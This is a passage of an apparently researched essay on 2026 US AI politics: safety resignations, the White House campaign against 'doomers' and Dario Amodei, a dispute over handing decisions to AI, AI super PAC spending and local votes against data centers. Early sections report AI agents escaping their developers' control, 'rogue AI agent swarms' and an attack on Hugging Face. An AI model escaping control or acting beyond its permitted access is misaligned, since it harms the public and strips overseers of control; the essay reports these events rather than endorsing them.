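Other researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings but had much less effect on Congress. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left the same year and was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth so he could criticize the company. Their complaints led five senators to write to OpenAI that July, but no leader of either party proposed a bill in response. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter about grave dangers to humanity. Personal sacrifice and inside knowledge therefore can't by themselves explain the difference in effect.

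The incidents explain more. When Sharma left, a system escaping its developer's control was mostly a prediction. By September, two leading labs had admitted it had happened. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such systems could do. The two senators had wanted their testing bill for a year, so they had a reason to choose the most persuasive example, and in the passage Axios published they chose the hacking. Klobuchar's promise in July also came after the first admissions and before the resignation. The incidents probably also helped Coxon's posts spread, so it is hard to say how much he added.

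Elections encouraged members of Congress to talk about AI more than to stay in Washington and vote on it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters he talked to, and perhaps the top one, though it still ranked low in most polls. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members gain from "position taking", meaning public statements that please voters whether or not anything comes of them. A senator could get credit for demanding guardrails in September without agreeing on preemption. Mayhew's theory fits the many announcements and the lack of votes, although a short calendar and a hostile president could also have produced that result.

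Unusually, the labs themselves called for caution. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Lehane wrote that OpenAI wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". By September 14, leaders of some of the largest AI companies had called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world that day.

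Executives rarely ask for something that makes investors sell, so these calls are harder to dismiss as advertising than a claim that a product is dangerously powerful. But leading companies can also gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, because they save money and keep their lead. Most of the calls, though not OpenAI's, also came too late to explain why lawmakers reacted on September 9 and 10.

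Calls to slow AI development helped the bill's opponents as well as its supporters. Thune could argue that the United States could adopt guardrails and still keep its lead. Johnson took the same calls as proof that no law was necessary, saying of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, also wanted the industry to regulate itself first, with Congress perhaps writing some of its rules into law later.

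### The letters of 2023

Public warnings from AI researchers had led to official meetings once before. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, but no major lab announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the three labs, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

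Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on May 4, between the two letters. In July, seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security. Senate leaders invited Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to a private forum in September, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety the same week. ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for this activity, since officials could see for themselves how quickly AI was improving. The letters probably did more to make extinction a respectable subject at these meetings than to cause the meetings.

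Congress passed no AI safety law then either. Thune and Klobuchar introduced their first bill that November, and the Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. In both years the labs made voluntary promises at the White House while a bill was pending in Congress. The main difference was that Biden wanted to regulate AI and could require some reporting under a 1950 law, while Trump opposed new rules and asked the companies to police themselves.

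## The White House campaign against AI "doomers"

While senators argued over the AI safety bill, President Trump and his allies tried to discredit the fears behind it. They attacked "doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI may destroy humanity, and effective altruism, the movement that has funded much of the research on that danger. By late September they had settled on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the symbol of both, but Trump then invited him to dinner.

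### The "hoax" and the memes

On September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026) reports his warning that without a slowdown, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The next day, in Ireland, Trump said people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force. On September 14, he posted several messages on Truth Social, including one that named Amodei. He called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

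Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, during Huang's on-stage interview at a conference run by the All-In podcast, which Trump's former AI czar David Sacks co-hosts. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over." Trump blamed China and the Democrats for the hoax, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*. Huang was more careful. He called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but praised Coxon's "great courage" and thought a company should pause if it felt out of control (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Nvidia supplies many of the chips that advanced models run on, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal.

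In one post Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies do sometimes ask for regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a 2009 law that put tobacco under federal control, and its smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. Sacks had accused Anthropic of also seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. His argument was incompatible with Trump's, because the same rules could hardly both enrich Anthropic and bankrupt it.

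The Department of War joined in with a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks called the organizations that wanted tougher regulation a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

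Pete Hegseth attacked effective altruism in February when he announced the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic. In September, officials used the same attack to answer a general argument about the dangers of AI.

### The memo about Amodei

In the week of September 21, a memo about effective altruism by a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House began circulating inside it. Axios obtained a copy but did not name the adviser (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly tying these subjects to Amodei. It mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency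 exchange FTX, who was once the movement's best-known donor.

The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who "built" the movement's network. This exaggerates his role. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, the pledge that launched the movement, in 2009. Amodei signed it early but was not a founder.

The family ties in what the adviser called "the Anthropic knot" are real. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to the movement, and joined Anthropic in 2025. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. Time magazine later found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Bankman-Fried's companies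 invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, before collapsing.

Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Dario Amodei has said he is not a member, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These statements may honestly describe how they see themselves, but they aren't evidence of where the company's people, money and ideas came from. Anthropic has also had good reason to distance itself from the movement since Bankman-Fried's fraud and the attacks from Washington.

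The memo exaggerates the movement's beliefs, though its description has some truth in it. Effective altruists generally hold that a foreigner's life matters as much as a fellow citizen's, not more, and they often give abroad because a donation can save more lives there. Some do fund work on the welfare of farmed shrimp. "Longtermists" think that protecting future generations should be a top priority, but many other effective altruists work mainly on malaria or poverty. Anthropic employs researchers to study whether AI models, the memo's "possible machine minds", might have interests that matter morally. The company treats this as an open question and has not proposed putting machines above Americans.

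The "pipeline" claim is also partly right. Groups linked to the movement have paid for AI safety research and encouraged graduates to go into it. But the fear is older than the movement. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In the 2000s Peter Thiel, who later financed Vance's Senate campaign, helped fund the institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky developed many of the modern arguments about AI catastrophe.

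### Written for the president

Trump hosted many technology executives at a state dinner that week, but Amodei missed it because of a scheduling conflict. Afterward, Trump personally invited him to a private dinner on Sunday, September 27 (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump*). It was their first meeting alone. When Anthropic had asked about such a meeting months earlier, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

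Before the dinner, Amodei's opponents sent the White House another document, a brief about Amodei himself. Nobody has publicly established who wrote it. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that the brief was meant for Trump to read and imitated "Trump Talk", the president's name for his posting style. One passage put "WRONG!" after a statement that Amodei had predicted AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs as soon as this year.

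Both documents were drafted with Trump in mind, but the adviser's memo dealt mostly with a philosophy, while the brief dealt with loyalty. The brief accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties", and presented the Pentagon dispute as proof that "he doesn't trust President Trump". This recast a contract disagreement about surveillance and weapons as a personal slight. Officials had long adapted documents to Trump's tastes. In 2017 Reuters reported that National Security Council staff put his name in as many paragraphs as they could, because he kept reading when he saw it.

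Some of the brief's claims have some basis in fact. Amodei had once compared Trump to a feudal warlord, and Anthropic had hired several of President Biden's officials. But the line about jobs is misleading. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI *could* eliminate half of those jobs within one to five years, and the author turned the earliest date in that range into a prediction.

Material like this can affect policy without changing voters' minds if the president reads and believes it. Such influence through a leader's personal views is unusually hard to detect from outside. A source familiar with the White House thought the brief would probably reach Trump, but there is no evidence that he read it.

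### The dinner and the lunch

Hours before the dinner, Trump said he would discuss Amodei's call for a slowdown. "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win,'" he told reporters, according to *"Let's go and let's win"* (Constantin, 2026). Several news organizations confirmed that the dinner took place, but none reported what the two men said.

Two days later, Amodei was at the White House lunch where Trump announced the labs' voluntary accord, which did not bind anyone to slow down. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, report that Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

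If the brief was meant to keep Amodei out of the room, it failed. Amodei got a hearing, but Trump's position did not visibly change. Amodei may have softened Trump's view of Anthropic, or Trump may have already decided he needed every major lab at the lunch. One source told Axios that the White House was "trying to get everyone seated at the table".

### The case against the doomers

Sacks and other critics make a serious argument along with their insults. A few very rich donors, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have funded research into AI catastrophe, career advice that steers graduates toward that research, and policy staff in Washington. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that the research institute RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open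 Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. People in this network, none of whom were elected, hire and cite one another, so an apparent consensus of experts may partly be one group's opinion repeated many times.

The critics also point out that the catastrophe has never happened and that nobody can prove it won't, so the argument can justify almost any restriction. The harms of slowing down are easier to see: delayed medicines, lost growth, and possibly lost ground to China. Anyone who believes superintelligence will be immensely powerful should be especially worried about an authoritarian state getting it first.

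Some of the hostility to effective altruism comes from outside the administration. In *Effective altruism*, an essay in the conservative Washington Examiner, Carroll (2026) describes a charitable philosophy that became a wealthy global movement seeking influence over AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues from the left that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

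### How far the concern extends

The strongest reply is that people outside the network share the fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called effective altruism "an incredibly flawed movement" in 2023, but in September 2026 he, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted AI development to slow down. Steve Bannon wanted mandatory testing, and the officials alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring could see the danger of hacking tools without subscribing to any philosophy.

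*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The effective altruism movement is tiny by comparison, and unrepresentative. In a 2024 survey, its members were 69 percent male and 75 percent white, with an average age of 32, and 70 percent leaned left. Its size and makeup make it easy to mock, but also unlikely to be the reason most Republicans worry about AI.

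Sacks could answer that the polls now reflect the network's success in spreading its message. That is plausible for fears of extinction, since few people would have thought of the danger unprompted. It is much less plausible for worries about jobs, children or electricity bills, which have other sources.

The summer's incidents also weakened the claim that the harms are speculative. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but not that losing control will kill everyone, so it is a better argument for stricter testing than for the most extreme predictions.

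The critics are right that if only American labs slowed down, their lead over Chinese labs would shrink. If they were six months ahead and paused for three while Chinese labs kept going at full speed, the lead would fall to about three months. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the labs would learn during the pause and whether China might also agree to one. But it is hard to portray Amodei as indifferent to the race, because he has consistently wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Trump, by contrast, decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there in return for a quarter of the revenue.

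The campaign didn't clearly win people over, either. Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seemed to grow after the campaign began, though one poll can't establish a trend. It may have worked better among Republicans, who were less likely than Democrats to think AI was moving too fast. To stop a bill, Trump only needed to persuade enough Republicans in Congress that supporting it would mean opposing him.

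### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November the criticism came from rival labs. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe to do so. Their reasoning resembles the argument for self-driving cars, that if machines are shown to make fewer fatal mistakes than people, insisting on human control leads to more deaths.

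Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a handover the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles. He noted that not everyone who expected it thought it was good.

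Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei told The New York Times that people would want AI to make "life-critical" decisions, though society would need time to adapt. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would. An old Anthropic product slide disclosed in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

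Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction covers most, but not all, of the remarks Mills quotes. In a 2024 essay, he imagined a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That role is closer to governing than to driving. However, he presented it as one possibility and suggested that the systems' judgments might derive from human values. His reply also does not establish what his employees believe, which was the main subject of the report.

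### Do rivals gain from these disputes?

Rivals have an incentive to present themselves as the labs that keep humans in charge. Keeping humans in charge appeals to politicians in both parties. Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, said that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". But by early December, Wang's and Altman's comments did not appear to have led to any contract, meeting or favorable decision. Both men may also have been protecting the whole industry, since some AI leaders feared that talk of a handover would feed the backlash against it.

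OpenAI gained from the February ban on Anthropic by accepting terms that Anthropic had refused, not by criticizing its rival.

The seating at the September lunch also casts doubt on the idea that officials reward companies for having the right opinions. Trump put Huang on his right and Musk on his left, though Huang had dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse and Musk had called for safety measures to catch up. Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump, and his relationship with the president evidently mattered more than his view of AI risk.

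### Why the autumn brought no new sanctions

No new federal sanction on Anthropic appears to have followed the campaign between September and early December. The Pentagon's designation, which the D.C. Circuit upheld two days before the dinner, remained in force but dated from the spring. The campaign did help the White House oppose new legislation.

Charities linked to effective altruism might have been easier targets than Anthropic, because the government can threaten their tax-exempt status. In a September 2 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators cited a New York Post report that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the status of left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations, some of it before the midterms. The senators reminded the Treasury that it is a crime for senior officials to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. The letter named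 no groups from the effective altruism movement, and no investigation of one has come to light.

The spring disputes differed from the autumn one in what the government wanted from Anthropic.

| | February | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Claude for "all lawful uses" | A fix for Fable 5, or its withdrawal | No specific concession |
| What Anthropic did | Refused | Kept the model online | Called for an industry slowdown |
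| What the government did | Banned its products and designated it a supply chain risk | Imposed export controls | Attacked its chief executive, then invited him to dinner |

The comparison suggests that refusing a demand is more dangerous for a lab than expressing an unwelcome opinion. But there are only three episodes, all involving the same company, so other explanations remain possible, including legal risk. Judge Lin had already found that the spring sanctions were retaliation, and a new sanction soon after Trump's posts would have given Anthropic's lawyers more evidence. The D.C. Circuit's ruling offered officials little protection because it rested on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

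The government also had more to lose by September. Anthropic was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, planned to sell shares to the public and made some of the most capable models in the country. Trump wanted to stay ahead of China, and AI shares were supporting the stock market. Punishing Amodei for wanting a slowdown would have been awkward, because Altman, Hassabis and Musk had by then asked for one too.

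## Campaign money, data centers and the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the government by financing two rival networks of super PACs in the 2026 congressional elections. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Many voters were concerned about the data centers that companies were building near their homes, and officials responded to that concern much more visibly than to either network's money.

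### Two networks and the crypto model

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave at least $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

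Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic does not allow the nonprofit to spend the $20 million on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

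Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so it can have allies whichever party wins. The networks and some smaller groups spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

The cryptocurrency industry had developed this model for the 2024 elections. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large sum and spent it opposing candidates who favored strict regulation and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. One of its targets was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When he lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase,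 said that opposing crypto was a good way to end a political career.

A fund like Fairshake can influence politicians it never spends money on, if they fear it will target them next. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for a bill the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of the dollar. Fear of Fairshake may have won some of those votes, but the bill also had other supporters, including President Trump.

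AI companies hoped for similar results. The groups backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

### Why the advertisements rarely mention AI

Fairshake's 2024 advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency, and most of the AI networks' advertisements did not mention AI. For example, Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law (the RAISE Act), over his former job at Palantir. Palantir supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, an agency unpopular with Democrats. Bores said he had left the company because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

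The obvious explanation is that AI regulation mattered little to most voters. Someone who will vote on prices or immigration won't change sides over a rule about testing AI models, so an advertisement about the rule would waste money. The networks had polls and consultants and were spending money on their judgment, so the subjects they chose are fairly good evidence that AI regulation was not deciding many votes.

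But a sponsor would also avoid AI if voters cared about it and disliked it. In that case, the industry's opponents should have been eager to bring it up, and by the autumn many of them were, at least about data centers. Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate for Senate in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Brown, who was running again in Ohio, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Sponsors seem to have avoided model testing because few voters cared about it, and data centers because voters disliked them.

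A few groups did mention AI. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the Republican senator the advertisement supported lost. Republicans also lost Senate races in several other states, so the advertisement may have made no difference.

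Running advertisements about other subjects also helps keep AI regulation a matter of quiet politics, because an advertisement about it would give voters a reason to pay attention.

### New York's 12th district

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He was a state assemblyman seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

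Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, a little less than those figures add up to. Even the lower number is a remarkable share of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries:

21.3 ÷ 50.7 = 42 percent.

Bores lost his race for Congress in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Leading the Future could count this as a success because Bores was the best-known sponsor of a state AI safety law. His loss might discourage legislators in other states from pursuing similar laws.

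But the money doesn't explain the result well. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so Bores should have won if spending had decided the race. Attacks may be more effective per dollar than praise, but nobody has shown that this was true in this race. Lasher also had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, and other groups spent roughly $17 million that came from neither AI network.

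Leading the Future did not gain much in Congress either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Bores has an interest in saying so, since he now runs an organization devoted to the subject. But the fight over one assemblyman cost more than $20 million and attracted a lot of coverage, much of it about who was paying.

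After June, the networks became more cautious. Sledge compared filings with independent race ratings and found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

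Ordinary campaign strategy may explain some of Leading the Future's caution, and the group might have done much the same even if AI had been popular. In a safe district, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, and fewer people vote in it, so money has more effect there. Crypto groups also put small sums behind likely winners in November to reward allies.

### The November results

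Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape important races and that super PACs favoring faster AI development struggled. Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a group that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. She lost to Andrews by about four points.

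The table covers some of the competitive general elections in which the two networks had spent money. Some of it went to the primaries.

| Contest | Network's position | Approximate spending | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | | | |
| South Carolina, Senate | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million, with an allied group | No |
| Montana, 1st district | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | No |
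| North Carolina, 1st district | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | No |
| Florida, 25th district | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Yes |
| **Public First** | | | |
| Florida, 25th district | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | For Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | No |
| Colorado, 8th district | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Yes |
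| Nebraska, Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Yes |

Public First's side won two of its four contests here, and Leading the Future's won one of four. These numbers are too small to show that either network was better at winning elections. A candidate's party predicts the results much better, since Republicans lost six of the seven races. AI money mostly went to losing candidates in these contests because it mostly supported Republicans in a bad year for the party.

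Other wealthy donors and candidates also lost. Texas voters rejected both Elon Musk's choice and the governor, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"*). Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, lost his Senate race despite having sued OpenAI in October.

### Why win rates are weak evidence

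A super PAC can report a high win rate without changing any result. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White used a slightly different count and separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favorites, but only 10 of the other 18.

Suppose that Fairshake had no influence at all, and that the 18 competitive races were as unpredictable as coin tosses. It could then expect

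74 + (18 × 0.5) = 83 wins out of 92, or 90 percent.

It actually won 84, or 91 percent. A fund with no influence would have achieved the same win rate, so the rate isn't evidence of influence. The money may still have helped, because some of the candidates may have started behind.

White found that crypto and AI super PACs won the races their candidates were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Because Leading the Future prefers safe seats, it would have a high overall win rate whether or not its advertisements worked. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare similar candidates in similar districts, only some of whom received it.

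Losing a race can weaken a political spending group, because its power to threaten lawmakers depends on its reputation. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate in 2026, and he won. White argues that lawmakers now have less reason to fear Fairshake, and they could draw the same conclusion about the AI networks that copied it.

### Local votes on data centers

People who feel they have no say over AI models can often vote on the data centers that run them. A large data center may use as much electricity as a city. It can bring construction jobs and property tax revenue, but neighbors worry about noise, water and their electricity bills. Bills can rise because a utility usually recovers the cost of new power lines and plants from its customers. If it spends $300 million on equipment for one data center and spreads the cost over a million households, each household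 pays $300, whether or not it uses AI.

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against data centers, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its figures come from CNBC and the election tracker Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

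The measures varied in strength. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Urbana, banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. In Illinois, some of the seven measures were only advisory, so officials can ignore them.

These results overstate how one-sided national opinion is, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organized, often in response to a project proposed nearby. But broader polls also found widespread opposition. In October, 71 percent of Ohioans told Bowling Green State University that they favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a data center in their own community.

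In the same exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question did not make people choose between issues, and AI ranks far lower in surveys that do. It also combined AI with data centers, and many people who have no opinion about frontier models have a strong one about a data center being built near them.

Ohio was the center of the movement (Gearino 2026, *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*). It held 21 of the 41 votes, and its local governments had already adopted 125 moratoriums (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The new Democratic governors of Ohio, Georgia and Texas have promised statewide moratoriums (Mansoor 2026, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*). Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity.

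A reasonable argument against deciding these questions by local vote is that neighbors bear the noise and construction while the benefits of AI go to people everywhere, so a town may refuse a project that is good for the country. If every town refuses, companies will build in places with weaker rules or abroad. But local refusal also gives a company a reason to make a better offer, such as paying for its own power lines, or to choose another site. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that many people now judge data centers from their experience of living near one.

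### Piqua recalls its commissioners

Piqua, an Ohio city of about 20,000 people, is where Meta plans a $1 billion data center that could use up to 1.4 gigawatts. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the site could need as much electricity as

1,400,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.2 kilowatts = about 1.2 million homes.

On November 3, residents prohibited data center development and recalled three city commissioners by large margins, according to Ali (2026), in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*. The three had supported Meta's project. Stanciuc describes them as the mayor and two commissioners, which is consistent if the mayor sits on the commission. WHIO's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026) reports that the ban is an amendment to the city charter, which a new commission can't simply repeal. The ban may not stop the project, since American courts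 often let a developer who already holds valid permits build under the old rules.

Few cases connect public opinion to officials so directly. The voters knew who had made the decision, most of them would have to live with it, and they could remove the officials responsible before the next regular election. None of these conditions applies to a senator's position on testing AI models.

Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member* describes another official who, as in Piqua, lost his seat after supporting a data center. The councilor had agreed to tax breaks for the project, and he objected that disagreement over a single issue should not be enough to unseat an official. Recalls do make it risky for local officials to approve anything unpopular, even when they think it will benefit the town over time. But the possibility of a recall also makes officials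 in neighboring towns pay attention before they vote.

### The governor of Texas changes course

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development". Ten months later he ordered the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, traces the steps between the two:

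- In June 2026, Abbott told the electricity grid operator and the utility regulator to make data centers pay in full for the infrastructure they need.
- On August 3, he announced a moratorium on new connections to the grid and ordered an audit of planned projects.
- On September 21, he extended the pause to environmental permits until that audit and a second one on water were complete. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he wrote.

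Abbott had practical reasons to worry, because developers were planning enormous projects and the state had to find electricity and water for them. But the Texas grid had been a known weakness since it failed in a winter storm in 2021, and he still courted the industry in 2025. The biggest changes by the summer of 2026 were that data centers were angering Texas communities and he was months from an election. Fear of voters best explains the timing of his orders and why each went further than the last.

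The change was less complete than Abbott's letter suggested. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports the regulator's reply that it was complying. The groups and the regulator may have been counting different things, since an agency can move an application forward without issuing the permit.

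Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed Abbott for the speed of construction, beat him in November despite his reversal. She wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. Texas sites already under construction include one for OpenAI's Stargate program and a 6,400-megawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic. A general moratorium would affect both labs' future sites in the same way, regardless of what either has said about safety.

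### Promises about electricity bills

Companies began making promises about electricity costs well before the election. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would pay rates high enough to cover the full cost of powering its data centers. Anthropic made a similar promise in February. In March, companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for the new power supplies they need.

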